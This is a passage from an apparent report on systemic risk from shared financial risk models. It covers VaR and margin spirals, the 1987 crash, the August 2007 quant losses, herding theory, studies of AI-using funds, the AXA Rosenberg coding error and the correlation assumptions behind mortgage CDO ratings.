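The fund from the first section has $20 of its own money and $80 of loans. Its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 20 per cent of its assets. If the assets fall by 5 per cent, the fund has $95 of assets and $15 of its own money. That supports only $75 of assets, so the fund has to sell $20 worth, about a fifth of what it owns. If the lender also raises the requirement to 25 per cent because of the turbulence, $15 supports only $60 of assets and the fund has to sell $35 worth instead.

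*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) describes two ways a price fall can lead to further selling. In a loss spiral, investors' losses force them to sell, which lowers the price and adds to their losses. In a margin spiral, higher margin requirements force them to sell, which leads lenders to raise margins again. The investors who would normally buy a cheap asset need borrowed money to do it, so when they can't borrow, the asset becomes harder to sell. Its price then swings more widely, and lenders ask for more margin. Lenders often can't tell whether a price has fallen because of bad news or because the sellers ran short of cash. If they assume bad news, they tighten their terms when buyers most need credit.

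Shim and von Peter (2007), in *Distress selling and asset market feedback*, distinguish a shortage of cash from a breach of a financial constraint, such as a minimum level of capital. The distinction affects how much control a firm has, because its risk committee can waive the firm's own VaR limit but not a margin call. A firm facing either problem can sometimes borrow elsewhere, raise new capital or renegotiate its debts instead of selling, but these options take time and cost most in a crisis.

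Margin calls helped bring down Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, in 1998. The fund bet that the prices of similar bonds would converge, and investment banks copied its trades. When the prices diverged instead, according to Danielsson and Shin, some of these investors received margin calls and had to close their positions, which caused losses and margin calls for the rest.

### October 1987

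The best-known case of rule-based selling, portfolio insurance, is older than VaR. In the 1980s many American pension funds and other large investors used it to limit losses on shares. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Long-dated put options on a whole portfolio were hard to buy, so investors imitated their effect by selling shares as the market fell and buying them back as it rose.

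Delta determines how much to sell. It is the change in a put option's value when the share price rises by $1, and it is negative because the right to sell at a fixed price is worth less when the market price is higher. Suppose a fund wants to insure a million shares and delta is −0.3. It keeps 700,000 shares and holds the rest of its money in cash. If delta moves to −0.5 as the price falls, the fund should keep only 500,000 shares, so it sells another 200,000.

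This works for one fund in a large market. Danielsson and Shin report that by 1987 investors were applying formal programmes of this kind to about $100 billion, around 3 per cent of the value of the US stock market. Kohli puts the amount at $60 billion to $90 billion. Neither figure includes investors who had told their brokers to sell if prices fell to a certain level.

Many portfolio insurers traded only once a day, when the market opened, using the previous day's closing prices. This kept costs down but let them fall behind on their sales. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October the market fell by about 10 per cent. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold about $12 billion of shares or futures, but they had sold only about $4 billion. They therefore began Monday 19 October with a large backlog. Buyers were so scarce that trading in many shares broke down, and investors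 turned to futures on the S&P 500 index, which fell well below the value of the shares themselves. US shares lost about a fifth of their value that day.

According to Danielsson and Shin's summary, the 1988 report of a presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady attributed the size and speed of the fall to portfolio insurance and similar techniques. But if $100 billion was 3 per cent of the market, the $12 billion of sales was less than half of one per cent. Sales that small should not have moved prices so far if other investors had been willing to buy.

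Gennotte and Leland (1990) argued in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* that selling by formula did so much damage because most other investors could not see how much of it there was. These investors took the sales as a sign that the sellers had bad news, lowered their own estimates of what shares were worth and held back from buying. In the model, the same sales do much less damage if investors know about them in advance. Leland had an interest in the matter because he had helped to invent portfolio insurance and to found a firm that sold it. The explanation is persuasive nonetheless, and it applies equally to VaR limits, since a buyer cannot tell whether a seller has broken a limit or has bad news.

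Portfolio insurance cannot explain the whole crash. Roll (1988) pointed out in *The International Crash of October 1987* that shares also fell steeply in countries where few investors used it. Portfolio insurance more convincingly explains why the American market broke down on that Monday than why prices fell around the world that month.

### March 2020 and September 2022

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to raise cash and even sold US government bonds, which usually rise in price during a panic. Official studies concentrate on margin. Schrimpf, Shin and Sushko (2020), writing for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, described a margin spiral among hedge funds. These funds had borrowed heavily to buy government bonds while selling futures on the same bonds, to profit from a small difference in price. When prices became volatile,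 the exchanges asked for more margin on the futures, and funds that could not pay had to sell bonds.

The *Review of margining practices* (2022), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and two other international bodies, found that initial margin requirements at clearing houses rose by roughly $300 billion that month. Initial margin is a deposit that covers possible future losses, and clearing houses are firms that stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. Clearing houses typically calculate initial margin from recent volatility, so these margin increases work much like the VaR loop.

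It is less clear that the hedge funds caused the turmoil. *Hedge Funds and the Treasury Cash-Futures Disconnect* (Barth and Kahn, 2021), a study for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, concluded that the funds' selling was probably a consequence of the stress rather than its main cause, and that quick action by the Federal Reserve may have stopped the selling from making things worse. These accounts are also based on leverage and margin, not on a risk figure that many investors took from the same platform.

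In Britain, the loop reached pension schemes in September 2022. Many of them had invested in British government bonds through funds that used borrowed money. Bond prices dropped after the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the leveraged funds needed cash quickly. Some pension schemes could not supply it in time, so the funds sold bonds, which lowered prices further, until the Bank of England began buying bonds. The fall in prices had not made most of these schemes less able to pay pensions in the long run, because it had also reduced the estimated cost of those pensions, often by more than the schemes had lost. But being long-term investors did not protect them from running short of cash.

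### What slows the loop

Small changes to the ten-fund example stop most of the selling. For example, if the funds estimate volatility with a half-life of 84 trading days, as in the short-term version of MSCI's model, they sell only about $4 million in total and the price ends 3.3 per cent down. But if prices keep falling for several weeks, this slower estimate will still rise, and it will then stay high for months after the market has calmed down.

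Leaving room under the limit works even better. The first fall takes each fund's VaR to $2.81 million, so none would have to sell if the limit were $3 million. If only five of the ten funds had this higher limit, the total price fall would be 4.9 per cent instead of 8.1. Firms are most likely to have used up this room after a long calm period, because low volatility lets them build large positions.

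Kohli's simulation gives some evidence that different settings help. In it, AI agents built on a few large models manage money for millions of clients. These agents are systems that pursue a goal over several steps with limited human direction. Using the same model mostly led agents to move money from one share to another, while selling across the whole market came from automatic risk rules that acted at the same time. Spreading clients over more AI suppliers made almost no difference to the worst market-wide sales. Combining three other measures reduced those sales by 63 per cent: varying the settings of the risk rules, spreading trades over several days and capping the agents' share of trading. These results come from one simulated market, and other assumptions about how the agents react could change them.

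A waiver directly stops a fund's sale, but it may need to last a long time. Suppose all ten funds get waivers after the first fall, and the asset goes back to moving by about 1 per cent a day. Their VaR would take about 35 trading days, or seven weeks, to drop back below the limit. During that time, someone at each firm would have to defend a risk figure above the limit.

Regulators can relax rules for a whole industry. British life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25 per cent fall in the stock market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the authorities suspended this test for several weeks, and in the summer of 2002 the regulator eased it to prevent forced sales. Danielsson and Shin cite both decisions as examples of officials understanding the danger of everyone selling at once.

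The last defence is a buyer with cash and no risk limit of its own. If such buyers halve the effect of each sale, so that $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent instead of 2, the total fall in the example is again 4.9 per cent. Persaud argued that the system needs investors who are free of the rules that bind banks and can afford a loss, and he thought hedge funds could fill this role. The events of March 2020 weaken the case for hedge funds, because many of them depend on lenders who can withdraw their money. An investor that uses only its own money is a safer choice, but it must also believe that the price is too low and be willing to buy before it knows where the fall will end.

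### Who has to sell

Risk limits bind some users of risk platforms much more tightly than others. Banks that trade on their own account and hedge funds with large loans are the most exposed. Under the international rules that took effect in 1998, a bank using its own risk model had to hold capital of at least three times its VaR, and the multiplier rose to as much as four if the model performed badly. Models tend to perform badly in a crisis, so VaR and the multiplier could both rise, and each increase would raise the capital requirement.

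Most asset managers are less exposed to this kind of forced selling. An index fund does not sell because volatility rises, though it must sell if its investors withdraw their money. Many other funds limit their risk relative to a benchmark. If volatility doubles across the market, the fund's risk and the benchmark's both roughly double, so the ratio between them hardly changes. A fund with a fixed ceiling in dollars or per cent lacks this protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission chose relative limits for funds that make substantial use of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Since 2022, such a fund's value at risk (VaR) has generally had to stay below twice that of a benchmark.

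Insurers and pension funds usually have obligations that stretch over decades, so in principle they can wait for prices to recover, but their regulators do not always let them. Shi and Werker (2011) studied investors, notably pension funds, whose VaR limits apply over a much shorter period than their investments. They found that such a limit helps these investors avoid large losses when conditions worsen but keeps them from gaining fully when shares recover, and that this drawback can outweigh the benefit. Other investors use a platform's figures only as information, as the Oregon State Treasury planned to, so a rise in those figures does not oblige them to sell.

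The $25 trillion on Aladdin is therefore a poor guide to how much its users might have to sell in a crisis. A better measure would count only the assets under fixed limits or margin requirements, and show how close each investor is to its limit. BlackRock does not publish this breakdown and could not produce a complete one from Aladdin's risk figures alone, because a client's lenders can raise their margin requirements at any time.

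## Why firms buy and sell the same assets at the same time

The ten funds in the previous section's example all held the same asset and followed the same rule for selling it. Real funds choose their own holdings, so such close agreement needs an explanation. Herding often happens slowly, as investors buy the same assets over months or years. This leads to crowding, where so many investors hold the same positions that one investor's sale hurts the rest. Crowding may do no harm until an investor has to sell.

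Economists explain herding in several ways, and the remedy depends on the cause. If managers buy the same shares because they copy one another, giving them different risk models will change little.

### Copying, caution and common causes

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. If the one person with a tip for A chooses first, that person goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they follow the initial leaning and also choose A. The third person learns nothing from the second, who would have chosen A with either tip, so they reason the same way and go to A, as does everyone after them.

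Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) call this an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose each person's private information is right 60 per cent of the time, and anyone who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin. A large crowd choosing one by one then settles on the wrong option about 37 per cent of the time. If the same people pooled their information before choosing, they would almost never be wrong.

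Cascades, in which people ignore their own information and copy others, are less likely among traders than among diners choosing a restaurant, because prices change as people trade. Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed that when a share's price rises with each purchase, a trader with bad private news still has a reason to sell. This prevents cascades in their model, though traders may still follow the crowd for a while if they are also unsure how much the others know.

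Managers can also herd because they fear being the only ones who are wrong. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) assumes that employers can't tell able managers from poor ones. Able managers pick up real information about an investment, so they tend to agree, while poor managers each respond to different noise. Employers therefore take agreement as a sign of ability. This gives a manager who doubts the popular choice a reason to make it anyway, because employers are less likely to blame him for a mistake that others also made.

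Investors can make the same trades without paying attention to one another. When interest rates rise unexpectedly, shares become less attractive to almost everyone, and many people sell some. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2000), in a review for the International Monetary Fund called *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe this as "spurious" herding because each investor would have made the same trade alone. Funds that track the same index or follow the same regulation may trade together for similar reasons. Spurious herding is often harmless, since prices ought to move when there is real news. But a fund that has borrowed heavily suffers just as much from a price fall whether or not the sellers were copying each other.

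### What shared software adds

A risk platform acts mainly as a common cause. When a supplier raises a volatility estimate, its clients' risk figures rise together, even if no client knows what the others are doing. The figures may rise by different amounts. BlackRock's *get the aladdin advantage* warns that Aladdin's risk calculations also depend on its users' inputs.

Firms that get identical risk figures trade in the same direction only if they hold similar positions. Suppose an insurer owns $100 million of bank shares, and a hedge fund has sold $100 million of the same shares short, meaning that it borrowed and sold them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If their shared risk model doubles its estimate of the shares' volatility and both firms halve their positions, the insurer sells $50 million of shares and the hedge fund buys $50 million, so the trades cancel out. If both firms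 had owned the shares, they would have sold $100 million between them. A shared risk model is therefore most dangerous when many firms already hold the same position.

Shared software can also strengthen the fear of being wrong alone. Suppose a portfolio manager who disagrees with a widely used model is right 60 per cent of the time. If the manager follows the model and it is wrong, people at many other firms have made the same mistake, and the chance of dismissal is 10 per cent. If the manager overrides the model and is wrong, the chance is 50 per cent. Following the model therefore carries a 6 per cent risk of dismissal, and overriding it a 20 per cent risk. The manager has a reason to follow the model even though clients would do better if the manager overrode it. As more firms adopt the model, mistakes made by following it become easier to excuse.

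Shared software can also make copying worse. A trader who sees ten funds sell may treat the sales as ten separate opinions about the asset, even if all ten sold because one model's estimate changed.

### August 2007

The best-documented case of crowding among investors who used similar models involved quantitative hedge funds in the second week of August 2007. These funds use computers to choose investments according to statistical rules. Many of them were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold others short in equal amounts so that a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly affect them.

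*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects the losses that newspapers reported at the time. A key fund at Renaissance Technologies, one of the industry's most successful firms, had lost 8.7 per cent so far in August. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities fund was down 18 per cent by 8 August, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund was down about 20 per cent. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which would essentially never happen if returns followed a bell curve. Other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses on the first two days, and the stock market as a whole rose.

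The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that resembled theirs. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in equal total dollar amounts. The further a share moved from the average, the larger the position. The strategy makes money when prices bounce back and loses it when they keep moving in the same direction for several days. A large investor selling in a hurry causes that kind of movement, so the strategy's losses can help detect forced selling.

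Khandani and Lo ran it on about 3,700 American shares. They also calculated the returns at 8-to-1 leverage, at which a market-neutral fund with $25 million of its own money holds $100 million of shares and sells another $100 million short.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy without extra leverage | Strategy at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
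| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund with these leveraged returns would have lost 25 per cent of its money between Tuesday morning and Thursday evening. If it kept all its positions, its loss since Tuesday morning would have shrunk to 7 per cent by the end of Friday. If it halved them on Thursday evening, the loss would have been 16 per cent, and if it closed them all, 25 per cent. Funds normally cut risk after such losses, and lenders and risk limits forced some to do so, but cutting risk lost more money than keeping the positions.

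Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to the rapid liquidation of one or more large market-neutral portfolios. The seller may have been a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund that had lost money on mortgages and sold its shares because they were the easiest to sell. July had been a bad month for credit investments, and funds usually finish valuing their holdings a few days after the month ends. The liquidation pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of those they had sold short. As those funds cut their own positions on Wednesday and Thursday, they added to the losses.

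Two details of the simulation support this account. Losses were generally heaviest on shares of medium-sized companies, where such strategies work best because they earn little on the largest companies and cannot trade enough shares of the smallest. The sharp rebound on Friday also suggests that hurried selling caused the earlier price moves, since bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect.

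The evidence is still indirect. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings, trading histories or brokers' records, so they could not identify the first seller or tell whether it had to sell. They call their hypotheses tentative and say that some people in the industry already knew the answer but were not free to give it.

Their follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011), found signs that the trouble had begun in July and lasted until the end of the year. It identified two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening of the market until 1 p.m. From Wednesday 8 August, traders who normally earn money by standing ready to buy and sell also seem to have withdrawn, which would help to explain why Wednesday and Thursday were so much worse than Tuesday.

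### Shared strategies or shared models?

The funds had similar strategies. They searched the same price histories, read the same research and so found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do better than expensive ones. As investors put more money into trading on these patterns, the profits shrank. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57 per cent a day before costs in 1998 and 0.13 per cent in 2007. To match the 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1.

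The evidence on shared risk models is thinner. Khandani and Lo write that the wide use of standard factor models from MSCI Barra, Northfield and APT "will almost certainly create common exposures". This is a reasonable inference, but they did not count how many of the losing funds used each model or test whether funds that used these models lost more than others.

A shared risk model could also have contributed by hiding bets that funds had in common. Many market-neutral funds used such models to remove their exposure to common factors. If two funds use the same factors and make the same bet on something those factors leave out, like the chip factory in the example of stocks A and B, the model treats the bet as specific to each stock. Both funds look safe and can justify borrowing more. Neither can see from its own risk figures that the other holds the same position.

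Crowding can happen without any of this. Khandani and Lo imagine many funds buying every share with an odd identification number and selling short every share with an even one. The rule is meaningless, but if one large fund abandons it quickly, all the other funds using it lose money.

A comparison with August 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was failing, also suggests that shared models were not the main cause. The simulated strategy showed no sign of stress that month, although Barra's models were already well established. By 2007 far more money was invested in such strategies, probably with more leverage. In the hedge fund database that Khandani and Lo used, the average share-trading fund grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. August 2007 is therefore strong evidence that crowded positions are dangerous, but only weak evidence about shared software.

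### How economists measure herding

The standard measure comes from *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices*, by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992). Jiang and Verardo (2018), in the internet appendix to *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, give the formula for one stock in one quarter:

HM = |p − p̄| − E|p − p̄|

Here p is the share of buyers among the funds trading the stock, and p̄ is the average of p across all stocks. The last term is the average gap that chance alone would produce if the funds traded independently.

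Suppose ten funds trade a stock and eight of them buy it, in a quarter when half of all trades are purchases. The gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If the ten funds decided by coin toss, the average gap would be 0.123, so the measure is 0.30 − 0.123 = 0.177. If 80 out of 100 funds buy, the gap is still 0.30, but coin tosses would produce an average gap of only 0.040, so the measure rises to 0.260.

Lakonishok and colleagues applied the measure to American funds, mostly pension funds, in the late 1980s and found an average of just 0.027. If half the managers would normally have been buyers, 52.7 per cent of those trading a typical stock were on the same side. Pension funds at that time did not trade as a herd, at least not from one quarter to the next.

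The measure can't show why the eight funds bought. The company may have joined an index that they all follow, or announced higher profits. A risk supplier may have lowered its estimate of the stock's volatility, or seven managers may have copied the eighth. The result is 0.177 in every case. The measure also counts each fund equally, whatever the size of its trades. Quarterly holdings don't show shares that a fund sells and buys back between two reports, so many of the trades of August 2007 would not appear.

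Researchers can rule out some other explanations for similar trades. Jiang and Verardo look for funds that follow what other institutions did in the previous quarter, and they adjust for each stock's size, price relative to book value and recent performance. Without this adjustment, a manager who likes cheap shares might appear to be copying others with the same preference. But their method is designed to detect imitation, which takes time. It may miss funds that respond to the same risk figure, because they can all trade on the same day.

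### Do users of one platform trade alike?

No published study appears to have compared the trades of investors who use Aladdin, or one of its rivals, with those of similar investors on a different platform. One obstacle is that official records of funds' holdings don't identify which software the funds use. Even Henderson and Walker's count covered only a third of Aladdin's clients.

The closest evidence comes from research on funds run by the same company. In *The Granular Nature of Large Institutional Investors*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2016) found that mutual funds in the same family changed their holdings in more similar ways than independent funds did. The researchers attribute this to functions that a large company centralises, including research and risk management. Shares owned more heavily by the ten largest institutions were also more volatile and fell further during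 market turmoil.

The same paper studies a 2009 merger of two large investors. Shares that the smaller firm had owned became more volatile after the merger. But a merger combines two firms' holdings, customers and research as well as their software, so the study cannot show what effect, if any, the software had. Funds in one family also tend to gain and lose customers at the same time, which makes them buy and sell together whatever model they use.

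### What is known about investors who use AI

Investors who say they use AI are easier to study, because American investment advisers describe their methods in public filings. Research on these investors tests a similar fear, that new technology makes investors behave alike. However, it does not concern risk platforms, and two funds that both use AI may have no model in common.

The results so far don't support the fear that AI leads funds to make the same trades. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) identified hedge funds that describe themselves as using AI to help predict prices or generate trades. These funds' returns were almost unrelated to one another. The average correlation between two of them was 0.021, compared with 0.124 between two other funds with the same broad type of strategy, according to *Artificial Intelligence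 and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper.

The paper's August 2025 version reported the opposite, that AI funds moved together more than other funds did. A result that reverses within about a year probably depends heavily on how researchers choose and classify the funds. The AI funds were also small, together holding about $12 billion in 2024, under 1.5 per cent of American hedge fund assets. An average correlation can miss a short crisis, too. In August 2007, the simulated strategy without extra leverage lost only 0.43 per cent over the week, so a weekly figure would have hidden the worst three days.

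The November version of *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines crises directly. It divides mutual funds and similar funds into two groups, according to whether their advisers disclosed using AI to invest in the brochures that describe their business. The main comparison of returns covers 601 funds whose advisers disclosed this and 1,422 whose advisers did not. Returns in the AI group moved together less than those in the other group, by 0.14 on a scale close to ordinary correlation. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.32 to +0.04, so the true difference could well be zero. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 or more.

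They then asked whether funds in the AI group sold more of the same shares as one another in March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, three periods of market stress. The overlap was slightly greater in the AI group in all three periods, but every interval again included zero.

The labels are another weakness because they come from 2025 and 2026 brochures. A fund in the AI group may not have used AI in March 2020, and an adviser that doesn't mention AI may use it anyway. When Meng and Chen had another AI model classify 365 advisers whose brochures contained relevant terms, it agreed with the original labels only about two-thirds of the time. With the new labels, the difference in how returns moved together roughly doubled to −0.28 and became statistically significant. The estimated extra overlap in sales in March 2020 rose from 0.016 to 0.177, though its interval still included zero.

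Portfolios have become more alike, but that may have little to do with AI. Meng and Chen followed 1,556 investment managers from 2013 to 2025 and measured the similarity of their bets against a benchmark. Similarity rose by 228 per cent when the benchmark was the managers' combined portfolio and by 28 per cent when it was the average manager's portfolio. Much of the change involved the ten largest stocks. Among the more active half of the managers, similarity did not rise once Meng and Chen left those stocks out. When a few giant companies grow faster than the rest, portfolios that already contain them become more alike even if nobody trades.

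Meng and Chen conclude that public filings "do not establish or exclude common-model fragility", because the filings show neither which models firms use nor when they adopted them. This conclusion is much weaker than that of the paper's April version, which used similar holdings data to support a claim that AI made extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. That estimate assumed that about 70 per cent of institutions used AI. Meng and Chen had inferred this figure from the growing similarity of portfolios, so the similarity could not also be evidence that AI had caused it.

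*AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, another paper by Meng and Chen (May 2026), reports a 42 per cent rise in the similarity of simulated institutional portfolios between 2013 and 2024. They set up the simulation to match patterns in real filings, so the figure shows what their model implies and does not measure what investors held.

*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) offers some evidence that similarity matters mainly in a crisis. The paper examines flows of money into and out of shares in 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. Its measure of herding by algorithmic funds was associated with larger outflows after US interest-rate shocks, but only when markets were already volatile. Faster trading alone had no comparable effect. The result is weaker without the 2008–2009 crisis, so it depends largely on one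 episode. Data on flows between countries also don't identify which models the funds were running.

### The data that would settle it

Meng and Chen list what supervisors would need to know about AI models: when each firm began using a model, who supplied it, which version it is, what data it uses, which investment decisions depend on it, and when people changed or overrode its output. The same list would work for risk platforms if it also included each firm's risk limits and daily trades. The supplier's name alone would not be enough, since rival platforms may use the same risk model. In an experiment with seven AI models, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found no significant link between sharing a provider and making similar trading errors.

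With those records, the best test would use a change in the model. Suppose a supplier decides months in advance to shorten the half-life in one of its models on a set date, and the change raises the estimated risk of bank shares by a fifth. No news about banks arrives that day. Over the following week, sales make up 58 per cent of users' trades in bank shares, compared with 50 per cent for similar funds that use a different model. Benchmarks and news affect both groups equally, so the difference of 8 percentage points is a fair estimate of the software's effect.

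The records could also show how the effect came about. If the extra sales came almost entirely from firms close to their risk limits, the limits caused the sales, and looser limits would help. If firms far from their limits sold just as much, their managers were treating the new figure as advice, and looser limits would change little. Records of overrides would show how many managers considered the figure and rejected it.

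Researchers could also check whether firms that switch platforms start to trade more like the new platform's other users. Pioneer made such a switch when Amundi took it off Aladdin. But firms often change their managers or strategy at the same time, as Pioneer did when it changed owners, so a scheduled change to a model would give clearer evidence.

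## What happens when a shared model is wrong

Every risk model is wrong to some degree. Model risk is the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or misused, and banks must follow special rules for managing it. Firms that share a model make the same mistakes at the same time. If each firm built its own, some would overestimate a risk that others underestimated, and many of the mistakes would cancel out.

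### How errors add up

Suppose 100 firms estimate the volatility of the same bond, and each estimate is typically 1 percentage point too high or too low. The variance of their average error is

(1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

Here N is the number of firms, s² is the variance of one firm's error (1 in this example), and r is the correlation between any two firms' errors. The formula comes from adding N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r·s², then dividing by N². Only the first term shrinks as more firms join.

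If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance is 0.01, so the average estimate is typically wrong by 0.1 percentage points. If r is 0.5, the variance is 0.505 and the average is typically wrong by 0.71 points. A hundred firms then do slightly worse than two firms with independent errors, whose average would have a variance of 0.5. Adding 900 more firms would lower the variance only from 0.505 to 0.5005.

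The average matters because market prices and total lending depend on the combined judgements of many firms. Those judgements can share errors even if the firms use different software, for example because their models use the same price history.

### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a fund manager based in Orinda, California, chose investments with a computer model that needed little human involvement. One part estimated what companies were worth, another estimated risk, and an optimiser weighed the two and recommended a portfolio. Barr Rosenberg, who designed the model, had earlier founded Barra, which makes factor models and now belongs to MSCI.

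The firm introduced a new version of the risk model in April 2007. Two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimiser, and nobody independently checked their work, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). Some parts of the risk model sent figures as decimals and others as percentages. The optimiser should have converted the decimals but did not, so it gave too little weight to common factors such as the risks of a particular industry or country.

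In the earlier VaR example, the 100-stock fund's market factor has a volatility of 1 per cent a day, or 0.01 as a decimal. If a program treats that decimal as 0.01 per cent, the fund's VaR drops from $2.34 million to about $0.23 million. An optimiser using that figure would do almost nothing to limit the fund's exposure to the market.

AXA Rosenberg's clients noticed the effects of the error, complaining of poor returns and of holding too much in certain industries. In June 2009 an employee comparing the next version of the risk model with the current one saw unexpected results, traced them to the missing conversion and proposed fixing it immediately. Barr Rosenberg refused, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). He told the staff who knew to keep quiet, to leave the error until the new version was ready and not to tell the chief investment officer.

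In July the firm told a client that market volatility explained the poor results. A team in London had been testing the model because of the complaints, and by August it was close to finding the error. In early September some staff who knew about the error admitted it existed. The investment committee approved a correction on 24 September, though some members did not know the change corrected an error. When a director asked about the model's performance in October, Rosenberg said he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error in late November, after the firm had finished correcting the code. Clients learned of it on 15 April 2010, almost ten months after it was discovered.

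A consultancy estimated that the error cost 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios a total of $216,806,864. The firm repaid this amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime bar from the securities industry (SEC, 2011). Neither admitted nor denied the findings. These were the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model, according to the SEC (2012).

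Concealment explains only the last few months of the losses. The error had already gone unnoticed for 26 months, partly because only Rosenberg and a small group of colleagues had full access to the code. The employee who found it did so by comparing two versions of the model. Firms that all rely on one model can't make this kind of comparison unless someone deliberately runs another.

### The correlation assumption behind mortgage ratings

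The failure of mortgage ratings before 2008 was far larger, and it came from assumptions that anyone in the business could look up. The ratings were for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pay investors from a pool of loans or bonds. Investors in the lowest layer, or tranche, bear the first losses. Those in the most senior tranche lose money only if a large part of the pool defaults, so their investment can be very safe even if the individual loans are not, provided that few of the loans default together.

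The Gaussian copula is a family of models for estimating how likely loans are to default together. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace its use in finance to Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who developed a version for large pools of similar loans between 1987 and 1991. As in a factor model, each borrower's fortunes depend partly on something common to all, such as the state of the economy, and partly on its own luck. A borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls too low. The probability that no more than a share x of the loans default is

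P(L ≤ x) = Φ[(√(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) ÷ √ρ]

L is the share of loans that default, p is each loan's probability of default, and ρ is the correlation between the values of any two borrowers' assets. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation.

Suppose a senior tranche loses money only if more than 30 per cent of the loans default. The formula gives these results:

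| Each loan's chance of default | Correlation | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | practically zero |
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.16% (1 in 630) |
| 2% | 0.6 | 1.3% (1 in 76) |
| 10% | 0.3 | 6.2% (1 in 16) |
| 10% | 0.6 | 11% (1 in 9) |

From about 2001, banks increasingly filled CDOs with mortgage securities, which were themselves slices of pools of home loans. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) describes how the rating agencies had separate groups for assessing mortgage securities and CDOs. The CDO groups treated the new products much like CDOs made of company debt. In November 2001, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities made from subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry.

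The agencies had little data to correct this. Subprime mortgage securities dated only from the 1990s, so their default records covered a period of almost constantly rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. When house prices fell across the country, many more borrowers defaulted than the agencies had expected, and they defaulted at the same time. In the table, a mistake about the probability of default raises the senior tranche's risk more than a mistake about correlation does, and the two together raise it about seventyfold.

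The errors that reached investors also mostly made CDOs look safer than they were, because sellers looked for such CDOs. Banks could download Standard & Poor's model and check which pools would earn a top rating. Some people in the business told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still pass, according to the pair's second paper, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014). If the errors had been random, some CDOs would also have looked too risky.

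Many buyers and managers did not make their own estimates. A senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs gave MacKenzie a blank stare when asked which correlation model the firm had used. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. According to NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis*, financial institutions around the world had written down more than half a trillion dollars by early 2009, including over $200 billion because of severely downgraded CDOs of this kind.

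Second opinions were common but did not prevent these losses. Benmelech and Dlugosz found in *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* that more than 80 per cent of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. Tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some sellers shopped around for the most generous agency. But if three agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates removes only 13 per cent of the error variance. US insurance regulators later replaced the ratings of many mortgage securities with the results of another shared model.

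### Why sceptics kept the formula

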